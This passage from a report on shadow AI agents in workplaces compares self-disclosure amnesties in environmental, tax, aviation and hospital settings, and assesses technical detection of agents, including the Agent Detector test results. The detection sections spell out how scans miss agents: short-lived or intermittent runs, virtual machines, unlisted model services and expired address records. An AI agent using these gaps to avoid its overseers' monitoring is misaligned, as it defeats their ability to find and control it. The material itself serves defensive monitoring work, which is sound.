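Pfaff and colleagues rejected an ungenerous offer as the full explanation, because such an offer should produce few disclosures of any kind, while this one produced many minor ones. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports that the EPA said many of the reported violations had been minor paperwork problems. In August 2008 the agency announced two initiatives that it hoped would lead to more disclosures of violations that were causing real damage.

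An employer that counts declarations could repeat the EPA's mistake. If staff declare 200 agents that summarize meetings, the employer still doesn't know whether anyone is running one with access to the payroll. It would do better to sort the declared agents by what they can access, and compare that mix with the agents it finds by other means.

### What happened after companies disclosed

The EPA never promised to inspect disclosers less often. When someone suggested during the policy's development that the agency take companies' audits into account in its enforcement, it replied that committing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), one inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious,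 because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others.

In practice, though, Stafford found that inspections fell by an average of four-fifths in the year after a disclosure. Facilities with bad records benefited most. A typical one had a 15.33% chance of an inspection if it stayed silent and less than 0.1% if it disclosed.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Closely watched facilities are more likely to disclose, and Stafford had to separate this from the effect of disclosing. To do so, she assumed that state immunity laws affect whether companies disclose but not how often regulators inspect them. Her own check supported this assumption, but other research on those laws casts some doubt on it.

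Toffel and Short used a different method and found a smaller reward. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed the resulting sample of nearly 20,000 facilities, all subject to the Clean Air Act, for up to five years after the disclosure. Disclosers received 17% fewer inspections than the matched facilities. Disclosers with clean records received 23% fewer, while those with past violations had no detectable reduction.

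The two studies therefore differ on which companies gained the most. Regulators may have given everyone a year of relief and then gone back to watching the old offenders, or air inspectors may have worked differently from waste inspectors. Either way, companies that disclosed do not seem to have drawn closer scrutiny from inspectors, which is what an employee with an undeclared agent is likely to worry about.

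Toffel and Short also asked whether the disclosers deserved lighter treatment. They counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which regular internal checks should help prevent. Facilities in this part of the study had averaged 1.7 releases a year. After disclosing, they had about 0.35 fewer a year than the matched facilities, a fall of 20%. Again, only facilities with clean records clearly improved, with a fall of 23%. The estimated 7% fall for the others could easily have been chance. In the published version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short concluded that disclosers improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators were right to shift their attention elsewhere.

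This is an argument for employers to relax checks after a disclosure only if the person who made it has otherwise kept to the rules. Someone the security team has already caught twice may disclose a third agent without becoming any more careful.

The way a regulator applies pressure also matters. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes another study by Short and Toffel, of hundreds of industrial facilities that had committed to policing themselves. Facilities that regulators watched closely complied better, but those that committed only after the EPA threatened to punish them did not improve. Short's explanation was that coercion turns a question of honesty into a game of cat and mouse.

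This complicates the design of an amnesty, because the same researchers found that enforcement prompts disclosures. A threat may get an employee to declare one agent without making her more likely to declare the next one. Routine scans that apply to everyone would probably do less damage than a warning aimed at one team.

### How much immunity is too much

An amnesty can also change how careful people are in the first place. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, tested this with data on pollution and inspections for industries in American states from 1989 to 2003. Some states had passed laws giving limited immunity to companies that reported themselves, some gave complete immunity, and some gave audit privilege.

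Guerrero and Innes reasoned that leniency has two opposing effects. It encourages companies to check their own operations, so they discover leaks sooner and the leaks do less harm. But companies that expect forgiveness also spend less on preventing leaks. Regulators then inspect less if companies seem to be policing themselves and more if they seem to be getting careless.

In the data, limited immunity and audit privilege were associated with less toxic pollution and fewer inspections, while sweeping immunity was associated with more of both. States chose their own laws, and those that chose sweeping immunity may have differed from the others in ways that changed over time. The comparison did, however, account for fixed differences between industries and for national trends.

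The result for privilege fits with Stafford's. If privilege reduced pollution but did not increase disclosure, companies were probably finding and fixing problems without telling anyone. That suits a regulator that wants cleaner air better than it suits an employer, who wants to know which agents exist as well as have them run safely.

An employer could limit amnesty to having an agent and failing to declare it. It could still hold employees responsible for pasting a customer database into the agent or giving it an administrator's password.

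### Offshore accounts and quiet corrections

An undeclared agent is more like a secret bank account abroad than a leaking tank. The owner of such an account chose to open it, profits from it, and can keep it for years if nobody asks.

Until 2008 Americans who hid money abroad ran little risk. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, then began to pursue foreign banks and their clients. In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping American clients evade tax, agreed to pay $780 million and handed over some of the clients' names. In March the IRS opened the first of several voluntary disclosure programs, and that summer UBS agreed to a settlement covering about 4,450 accounts. People who joined the programs paid their back taxes with interest and penalties, including a penalty that began at 20% of the account's highest balance and later rose to 27.5%. In return they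 could expect to avoid prosecution.

When the IRS closed the last of these programs in 2018, it announced that more than 56,000 taxpayers had used them and paid a total of $11.1 billion. Participation peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 by 2017.

Many people took a different route. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to estimate how many people the enforcement effort had prompted to report a foreign account by any means. They arrived at about 50,000 people with about $100 billion between them. Most of these people never entered a disclosure program or admitted to having done anything wrong. They simply started reporting the account. (The IRS total covers everyone who joined a program up to 2018, while this estimate covers the response to the early enforcement, so the two figures can't be subtracted from each other.)

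A "quiet disclosure" of this kind could spare a taxpayer the penalty, unless the IRS asked why the account had not been reported before. In the first program, someone whose account had once held $500,000 would have owed a penalty of $100,000 on top of the tax. The IRS warned against quiet disclosures but often failed to notice them. In *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified more than 10,000 possible quiet disclosures, far more than the IRS had detected.

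The quiet disclosures still benefited the government. Johannesen and colleagues estimated that the disclosures caused by enforcement raised reported investment income by $2 billion to $4 billion a year and tax revenue by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year. Judging the policy by the number of people in the program would have missed much of this gain.

An employee can also make a quiet correction. Shortly before a scan, she might register her agent as if she had set it up last week. The employer then knows about the agent, its owner and its access, which is most of what it wanted, but not that the agent has been reading customer emails since the spring. Or she might delete the agent and say nothing. That reduces the risk from then on, but an access key or scheduled script may survive, and nobody will think to look for it.

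### Pilots who report to NASA

American aviation has shown since the 1970s that people can report mistakes honestly with almost no penalty. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

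The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over handling the reports. The program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person for more detail. They then remove everything that could identify the person and return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of the report. NASA puts the anonymous version in a public database and alerts the FAA or others if the danger seems urgent.

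If the FAA learns of the incident another way, the pilot can show the strip. The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver applies only if the pilot reported within ten days, didn't break the rule on purpose, and had no violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a basic lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

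This arrangement changes the calculation in the economic models, where a person who reports gives up the chance of going unnoticed. A pilot who reports to NASA gives up nothing, because the report doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out. The report also gives the pilot some protection if the FAA finds out another way.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody can use them to work out how often a given error happens. If 300 reports of flying at the wrong altitude remain after analysts merge those about the same event, at least 300 such errors took place, but the true number could be 400 or 40,000. If the reports rise to 600 the next year, pilots may be making more mistakes, or more of them may have heard about the waiver. Pilots also have most to gain from reporting when they think a controller noticed, so the errors nobody saw are probably the ones most often missing.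 It is also hard to say how much safer the system has made flying. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by government auditors that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national program for evaluating the system's effectiveness.

An employer could copy the idea by having an outside firm receive reports about agents. An anonymous report can't be entered directly in an agent register, because the register needs to list an owner. But the firm could question the employee before removing the name, as NASA's analysts do. It could then tell the security team that a particular calendar plug-in asks for too much access, or that several people in one department have built the same workaround. The employer would learn what its staff need and what the risks are, but would still need another way to find out who owns the agents.

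### What hospital reports miss

Nurses and doctors are supposed to file a report when treatment harms a patient. Hospitals can check these reports against better evidence in the patient's file, which usually contains traces of the harm whether or not anyone reports it.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of finding harm among 795 patients at three American hospitals. In the most thorough method, trained reviewers searched each file for clues, such as a prescription for an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery, then checked whether treatment had injured the patient. They found 354 cases of harm. An automated search of billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded 4.

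A larger review reached a similar but less extreme conclusion. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department examined harm to older and disabled patients insured by Medicare. Staff had reported about 14% of the cases. In roughly three-fifths of all the cases, staff had not thought they should report the event. Another quarter were events that staff normally reported but had not reported this time.

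Fear may explain some of this silence, but much of it seems to come from confusion about what counts as reportable. The nurses knew about the reporting system but didn't recognize a patient's bedsore or drug reaction as an "incident", much as an analyst may not report her agent because she thinks of it as just a script.

The comparison also shows that an audit can miss most cases. The automated method found almost nine times as many cases as the voluntary reports but still missed about nine-tenths of what the reviewers found. An employer that runs a quick scan after an amnesty may find many more agents than staff declared and conclude that it now has nearly all of them. To test this, it could choose 30 employees at random and go through their accounts and devices in detail with each of them. The number of agents found this way that were in neither the declarations nor the scan would give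 a rough idea of how many are missing elsewhere.

#### When more reports are good news

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. She found more errors in the units where nurses worked well together and thought highly of their manager, although she had expected fewer.

The most likely explanation was that nurses in the better units were more willing to talk about their errors. Edmondson asked a second researcher, who did not know the error figures, to observe the units and interview the staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Nurses in the most open units described mistakes as a normal part of the job that people needed to discuss, while those in the least open units expected to be blamed for them.

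Eight units are a small sample, and the good units could have made more errors for some other reason, such as sicker patients. But the study suggests that it is risky to judge a team by the number of problems it reports. One department may declare 30 agents because people trust their manager, while another declares none because its manager once reprimanded someone over ChatGPT. If the company praises the second department for its discipline, the first will have a reason to declare fewer agents. A sample check in both would show whether they differ in how many agents they use or only in how many they disclose.

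### How far the comparison with agents holds

Most of the environmental evidence is about companies. A company has lawyers who can estimate the chance of an inspection, and it can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. An employee has to guess that chance and could lose her job. She may respond more strongly to a visible audit than a company does, but she may also need a firmer promise of amnesty before she comes forward. The tax records are more helpful here because they concern individuals, although people with secret Swiss accounts could generally afford good advice.

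Aviation and hospitals mainly deal with unintentional errors, such as a pilot drifting off course or a nurse giving the wrong dose. These are easier to forgive because colleagues can imagine making them. An employee sets up an agent deliberately, and the FAA's waiver would not cover her if she knew it was against the rules. It might cover the many others who didn't know the rule or didn't realize it applied to them. An employer could offer these people something close to the pilots' terms, with no penalty and few questions, and make a more limited promise to those who were told to stop and carried on.

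The hardest difference to get around is that a pilot's mistake is already over, while an agent is usually still running and its owner may lose it by disclosing it. Owners of offshore accounts faced a milder version of this problem, since they could keep an account they declared but had to start paying tax on its income. Thousands declared their accounts once banks began handing over names, though most of those who responded to the early enforcement did so without confessing to past evasion. Staff will probably respond the same way if they can keep a declared agent and believe a search is coming. If the search is real but disclosure means losing the agent, more of them will delete it or move it to a personal account.

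## Technical audits: which agents can be found

Employees are more likely to declare an agent if they expect the employer to find it. How likely the employer is to find it depends on the kind of agent and where the employer looks.

### What an employer can inspect

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Visits to AI websites, and programs that call a known model provider | Models that run on the laptop itself, laptops outside the company network, unfamiliar services |
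| Installed software | Packaged products, such as desktop apps and coding assistants | Scripts, which have no installer |
| Running processes | Anything active at the time of the check, including home-made scripts | Anything idle at that moment |
| Configuration files | The tools and model services that an agent can use, even when it is off | Scripts with no settings files |
| Account permissions | Cloud agents with access to company mail, files or applications | Agents that use no company account, or that log in with an employee's own access key |
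| Spending records | Paid subscriptions and bills for model use | Free tools, and tools that employees pay for themselves |

Many companies send web traffic through a gateway that compares each destination with a catalog of known applications. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 entries, and that Microsoft's product cannot discover an application missing from the catalog. A gateway also can't identify which program on a laptop opened a connection. If an approved application and an unapproved script call the same model, their traffic may look the same.

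*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a more elaborate form of traffic analysis, a classifier that recognizes individual agents from encrypted traffic using only metadata. Canale and Soulis report that one system of this kind scored 0.866 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An employer would have to train such a system on each agent, and the employer would get a probability instead of the name of a program and its user. The method is also intrusive, because an observer who knows which agents a person uses over time can infer sensitive facts about that person.

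Checking account permissions matters most for finding cloud agents, which may leave no trace on a laptop. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) describes an employee who adds an AI meeting tool and clicks "Allow" when it asks for access to files or a calendar. An administrator can usually look up that permission later, which is how Google Workspace customers could check for Context.ai's product after the Vercel breach. Reco, which sells software for finding AI tools, advises starting with permissions that show 60 or more days of activity (SC Media, *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*).

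Companies create service accounts and access keys so that software can log in without a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that companies create these outside the process for adding and removing staff, and never review them. A service account from a finished project can therefore keep its access to a customer database for years, and auditors who find an agent using that account in a log may not be able to trace it to an owner.

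Spending records probably reveal less. In the Melbourne survey, which Canale and Soulis cite, 70% of those who regularly used AI for work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer. Spending records may be more useful for finding agents than chatbots, since an agent that calls a commercial model all day costs someone money.

### Nine classes of agent and six layers of evidence

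The most detailed public account of what agents leave behind on a laptop is Canale and Soulis's paper of November 2026, which covers Windows. They distinguish six layers of evidence:

- identity, such as a program's file name, location and publisher's signature
- runtime, meaning the command that started a program and the other programs it has started
- network, meaning its connections and the services at the other end
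- installation records
- configuration, including saved settings and lists of MCP servers
- history, meaning the traces Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier

They then sort agents and related software into nine classes and rate how visible each class is in each layer. The last column below lists the layers that provide the main evidence.

| Class | Examples | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Every layer except installation |
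| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, the ChatGPT app | Every layer except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf | Every layer except runtime |
| Assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models on the laptop | Ollama, LM Studio | All six layers |
| Browsers and browser extensions with agents | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
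| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Runtime, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers | Runtime, configuration |

An agent can fall into several classes at once. For example, Claude Code may run inside another company's code editor and start its own MCP servers.

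Packaged products are easy to find because they leave a lot of evidence. On the test laptop, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including an editor extension, settings folders and a record of its last activity. A short Python script that did similar things left only a shell (the program that carries out typed commands) and a connection to a model provider, and both disappear when the script stops. Windows may still record that Python ran, but that alone doesn't show that an agent was running, because Python has many other uses.

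The employees who write such scripts are often the analysts and developers with access to the most interesting data. A software inventory can show an employer which products its staff have installed, but it will miss almost everything they have built themselves.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Auditors can look for a script without a product name by its behavior. Agents keep a connection open to a remote service and run commands between messages, but so do many everyday developer tools. For instance, a routine command for adding a software package downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation commands in a shell.

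Canale and Soulis put the problem formally. Let *β* stand for a program's behavior, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections. Let *ι* stand for identity, the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) and *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*)

A detector *f* that uses only behavior has to treat the two alike:

*f*(*β*(*a*)) = *f*(*β*(*b*))

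If an agent and an ordinary program look the same to a detector, it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the other program. For example, a script might contact a language model every five seconds and send commands to a shell. If someone changes the address so that the script contacts a public library of software packages instead, it behaves the same way but is now ordinary automation.

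Canale and Soulis admit that the statement is trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs behave almost identically to agents, and a developer's laptop has many of them. The argument does not rule out a better behavioral detector, because real agents and real automation could differ in finer details, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives. Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules about connections and shells.

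Identity alone doesn't show that a program is an agent either, since a chat program may connect to the same model. Agent Detector, the open-source program that Canale and Soulis built, therefore reports a probable agent when a program is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell. Its catalog covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services, and it looks for settings, MCP servers and models on the laptop. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of files.

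### How well the detector worked

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 benign workloads. They ran the whole set five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

The synthetic agents copied the traces of real agents without doing any actual work. Most kept a connection open to a real model service, which rejected their invalid key, and sent a harmless command to a shell every five seconds. The components were AI software that doesn't act by itself, such as an MCP server without an agent. The benign workloads included three behavioral twins and five routine developer tasks, such as downloading packages or compiling a program.

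For comparison, Canale and Soulis tried a detector that used only product names and two simple behavioral rules. The table includes a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 | Components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Connection and shell, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
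| Connection and shell, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The product-name method could not detect the synthetic agents because none of them was a product. Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. Elsewhere on the laptop, the broader rule also flagged an ordinary code editor and the program that runs the Windows desktop.

Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look better than it is. Canale and Soulis had corrected it after seeing how earlier versions did on the same test, which gave it an advantage on the cases those versions got wrong. One version raised a false alarm about a benign workload, and the next missed every agent whose provider shares its servers with unrelated websites. With only 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is also wide, from 74% to 100%, even for agents just like these. In the administrator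 runs, it found 11 of the 12.

Canale and Soulis also tested the detector on the laptop's real AI software, and its results matched a separate inventory for all nine tools they looked up. Three of the nine were leftovers from removed programs, which the detector correctly labeled as leftovers. With administrator rights, it also reported two background services as active, although they run whether or not anyone is using the application. An employer that only counted detections could mistake an old folder or an idle service for an agent in use.

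#### Agents that work now and then

Most of the synthetic agents were active all the time, which is unusual for real agents. One was intermittent. It called its model every ten seconds, closed the connection five seconds after each call, and opened a shell only briefly. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals while it was working, and the detector found it in 15 scans (38%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 54%). The detector caught the connection and the shell together in only 4 scans, and it needs both to report a probable agent instead of just a program that connects to a model.

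The 38% applies only while the agent is working. Suppose a similar agent works for ten minutes once a week on a laptop that the employer scans every hour. The chance that a scan falls within those ten minutes is one in six, so the chance of finding the agent in a given week is:

1/6 × 0.38 ≈ 0.06

At that rate, the employer would need about eleven weeks for an even chance of finding it. If the agent worked through an eight-hour day, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it. Both figures assume that the scans are independent, but that assumption can fail when the scans and the agent both run at regular intervals. In the main test, all five administrator runs missed the intermittent agent because the scans kept arriving at nearly the same point in its cycle. An employer could avoid this by varying the scan times.

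The detector also recognizes some providers more easily than others. Anthropic publishes addresses that only its service uses, so the detector can recognize a connection to them at any time. Other providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to check a temporary list that Windows keeps of recently visited names. Canale and Soulis ran 12 agents that each kept a connection open to one of four such providers for six minutes. After 295 seconds, the detector could not identify any of the connections, though all 12 were still open. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps such a connection open for a long time.

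The detector completely missed three other kinds of agent: one that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that used a model service missing from the catalog. It does not cover unmanaged personal devices or agents that run entirely in the cloud. Catalogs also go out of date. OpenClaw appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed theirs, so only the general rules could find it.

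Continuous recording logs each program and connection as it starts, so it would catch many of the short-lived agents. It would also give the employer a far more detailed record of what its staff do all day. A scan takes only about 0.15 seconds, and a day of hourly scans uses less than ten seconds of processor time.

### Commercial scanners and cloud agents

Microsoft's security software, Defender, can also find agents on Windows laptops. In June 2026 its preview version looked for a fixed list of products and their MCP settings. The list included Claude Code, ChatGPT Desktop, Cursor and OpenClaw, but lists like this don't include home-made scripts. A month earlier, Microsoft's separate shadow AI page for administrators could detect only OpenClaw.

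Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. If an employee runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, the inventory shows one agent. This is a sensible way to count installations, but it doesn't distinguish between uses, and the employee may be fixing a website in one folder and processing salaries in another.

Cloud agents are easier to find if staff build them on the employer's own accounts. Microsoft's inventory lists agents on laptops, on its own platforms and on supported outside platforms, so an agent on the company's Amazon or Google cloud account can appear there. An agent on a personal account with an outside provider won't appear in the same way, so the employer has to rely on permissions to company accounts or on network records to find it.

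Even a thorough search may leave managers too confident. Of the 27 Australian organizations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, 26 described shadow AI as common. The remaining organization had seen none, which it credited to blocking unapproved tools early. The blocking may have worked, or it may only have pushed AI use onto personal devices.

### What vendors' scans show about hidden AI

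The most widely quoted figures come from companies that sell products for finding unsanctioned AI. One of them, Reco, reported in August 2026 that IT or security had approved only 20% of the AI tools it observed at 62 large enterprises (Lagonsin, 2026, *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*).

That percentage counts tools, not people or use. Suppose a company has 5 approved assistants that 900 employees use every day, and 20 unapproved tools with one user each. Then 80% of its AI tools are unapproved, but at most 20 people use them. Lack of approval also doesn't mean nobody knew about a tool.

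Reco's comparison with other software is more informative. Companies in its data had authorized 79% of all their online business applications, so they seem to be much further behind on authorizing AI tools. However, SC Media notes that Reco counts browser extensions and MCP servers as AI tools. Many companies have never required approval for such small add-ons, whether or not they involve AI.

Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) also reports 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees at small and mid-size firms, which the sample of 62 large enterprises does not cover. An employee with a dozen unsanctioned browser extensions counts a dozen times, so the figure does not mean that 41% of employees use such tools.

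In *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), the security company Snyk makes the even stronger claim that most security programs see only about a third of their organization's AI. Canale and Soulis cite this as evidence that most AI tools go unfound, but Snyk measured how many AI components code repositories contain. According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026), Snyk scanned about 1.39 million repositories belonging to 3,044 customer accounts. It found an average of 0.080 AI models per repository, and 0.241 AI components when it also counted agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and other tools.

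0.080 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 0.33

Models therefore make up a third of the components. Snyk assumed that security teams list only models and concluded that they cannot see the rest. A company with a complete register of every framework and MCP server could have the same ratio.

Canale and Soulis also draw on Snyk's data from developers' machines. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and 43% used two or more AI coding tools. These figures are good evidence that agent tools are common on the machines Snyk scanned, but they don't show how many were unapproved or unknown. Canale and Soulis report that Snyk found MCP servers outside the company's central inventory, but Snyk wrote only that they "may be" outside it.

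Companies that buy a scanner may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they suspected a problem, or because they take security seriously and have fewer hidden tools than most. The vendors, like the survey sponsors, gain from high numbers. Reco's page ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, and Snyk's announcement presents Snyk's platform as the remedy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Snyk used the data on developers to support a product launch.

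None of these figures measures the share of agents that a particular employer has missed. To estimate that share, the employer needs to thoroughly check a random sample of its staff.

### What a scan cannot learn without the user

After a scan finds an agent, the security team still has to learn what the agent is for. Suppose the scan detects a Python program that connects to a model and runs commands on an accountant's laptop. The program could be tidying file names or preparing the figures that the finance director sends to the board each month. The technical evidence could look the same in both cases.

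The scan can roughly establish what the agent can reach. Microsoft (2026) planned to map each agent to its device, its MCP servers, its associated accounts and the cloud resources those accounts can reach. This helps the team estimate the damage an attacker could do by taking control of the agent. But an agent with access to 10,000 customer files may have opened only three, and a list of permissions doesn't show which three or why. Agent Detector can't show this either, because it is designed not to read content.

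A scan also doesn't show who depends on the agent. If the security team removes the accountant's program, it may find out days later that three colleagues were waiting for its output. Adebayo also warns of agents that keep running after their creators leave the organization. There may then be nobody to ask, and someone has to find the people who still use the results.

The software can also only partly check whether a use was approved. It can compare a product's name with a list, but a manager may have allowed a pilot in an email that never reached the list. An employee may also have connected a listed product to data that nobody meant to include. Reco makes a similar point about tools that can both read local files and reach the internet, as 62% of the 500 published MCP servers it examined can. Whoever installed such a tool may have wanted only one of those abilities and never considered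 the combination.

The team could settle most of this in a short conversation with the employee who uses the agent. It needs to ask what the agent does, which data it uses, who relies on it and who agreed to it. The answers are more likely to be honest if the scan hasn't already made the employee feel like a suspect.

### What monitoring does to trust and rule-breaking

Electronic monitoring seems to have small average effects on employees' well-being. In a meta-analysis of 70 independent samples, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that monitoring correlated with slightly lower job satisfaction (*r* = −0.10) and slightly higher stress (*r* = 0.11). Each correlation accounts for about 1% of the variation between employees. But these are averages across many kinds of monitoring, and a system that records every keystroke may do much more harm than one that lists installed programs once a month.

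Monitoring may provoke the behavior it is meant to prevent. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Yost and colleagues in which electronic surveillance aroused reactance, the urge to resist a restriction on one's freedom. The more reactance employees felt, the more they intended to act in ways that harm their employer. That finding is about intentions, and people who already resent their employer may react more strongly to surveillance. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, reports that harmful behavior is sometimes more common under monitoring.

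Some evidence also suggests that monitoring deters people from breaking rules. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes a call-center field experiment by Nagin and colleagues, whose results fit a model of "rational cheaters", people who break rules when they expect to get away with it. The paper contrasts this with the economist Bruno Frey's argument that monitoring can reduce effort by weakening people's own motivation to work well. Both effects could occur in the same office. A scan may persuade one employee to declare an agent but make a colleague, who had planned to mention hers, less willing to cooperate.

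Explaining the monitoring may help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* suggests clear rules and procedures, so that staff see an automated system as replacing human surveillance rather than adding to it. But in a study by Holt and colleagues, described by Ethical Systems, people thought a company with high levels of monitoring was less ethical, and the usual justifications did not change their view. Collecting less data may therefore help an employer more than improving the explanation.

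Most of this research is about monitoring how well or how hard people work. A list of AI tools is less personal than a recording of someone's calls, but Canale and Soulis point out that hourly detections for a named user add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent. This is another reason to withhold the results from line managers and to delete old records.

### What the law allows

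In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies because the scan results are about identifiable people. Canale and Soulis explain that a private employer can typically use its legitimate interest in securing its systems as the legal basis for scanning. Consent is a poor basis because employees can rarely refuse freely. The employer may collect only the data it needs and must tell staff about the collection. If the monitoring is likely to put employees' rights at high risk, the employer must first carry out a formal impact assessment. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop requires one.

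National employment law can also require employers to consult works councils. French employers must tell staff about a monitoring tool before they use it to collect personal information, and those with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council before introducing it. Restrictions on employees' rights must also be proportionate, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. In Germany, the works council has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors staff, so an employer generally needs its agreement.

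The United Kingdom kept the main GDPR rules after leaving the EU, so employers there also need a lawful basis to monitor workers, must tell them about ordinary monitoring, and must assess high-risk monitoring in advance. The UK has no general equivalent of the French requirement to consult a works council, but in its guidance the data protection regulator encourages employers to seek workers' views.

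American employers have more freedom. No general federal law requires a private company to announce a scan of its own laptops. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but has exceptions for consent and some business purposes. A company with a union may have to bargain over new surveillance. New York's 2021 law on transparency in electronic monitoring, which DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* cites, requires private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to give new staff written notice and get their acknowledgment. The law applies more clearly to network monitoring than to a list of installed programs. California's privacy law requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect.

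Searching personal devices is more sensitive everywhere, because it can expose an employee's private life and other people's data. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring already extends to personal phones and computers that connect to company systems, and recommends narrower monitoring focused on the actual risk. For AI agents, that could mean checking which applications have permission to access a company mailbox instead of searching the employee's phone.

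### A notice that the user has to acknowledge

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to inform employees rather than monitor them silently. When a scan finds an unapproved tool with enough confidence, a window opens on the user's screen. It lists the AI tools the detector found and marks which ones the company has approved. It also shows text written by the company, a link to its AI policy and an address for questions. The user has to tick a box before closing the window, and the software records which version of the text the user accepted. The software never blocks or removes anything.

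Microsoft's guidance for administrators, by contrast, describes scans that run without notifying users. This avoids interruptions, but it doesn't help the many employees who don't know that their company has a policy.

The acknowledgment is not consent or permission to keep the tool, and the notice returns at every scan that finds the agent. The acknowledgment also doesn't prove that the person read the text, since another program running under the same account could create the record. Employers still have to inform staff before monitoring begins. Canale and Soulis recommend a first phase without notices, to find out how many false alarms occur before anyone gets interrupted, but employers have to inform and consult staff before this phase too.

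People could easily start clicking away an hourly reminder without reading it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and suggest that employers will want to show it less often once a user has accepted the current text. They have not yet tried the notice on a real workforce, so nobody knows whether it leads employees to contact the security team, stop using the agent or move it elsewhere.

The design also leaves out questions that only the user can answer. An employer could add a few lines to the window asking what the agent does, which data it uses and who relies on it, with an option to report a detector error. The employee could then explain before anyone drew conclusions from the scan.

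## Bans, amnesties and registers in workplaces

OpenClaw was an early test of how employers respond when staff install AI agents themselves. The agent launched in November 2025 and can clear a user's inbox or book a restaurant on instructions from a chat app. By February 2026, companies were banning it.

### Bans on OpenClaw

*AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted OpenClaw early that month. Kakao's notice to staff covered its internal network and work devices. The Meta executive who threatened his team with dismissal over OpenClaw feared a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment, according to Hills's *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*, which summarizes a Wired report.

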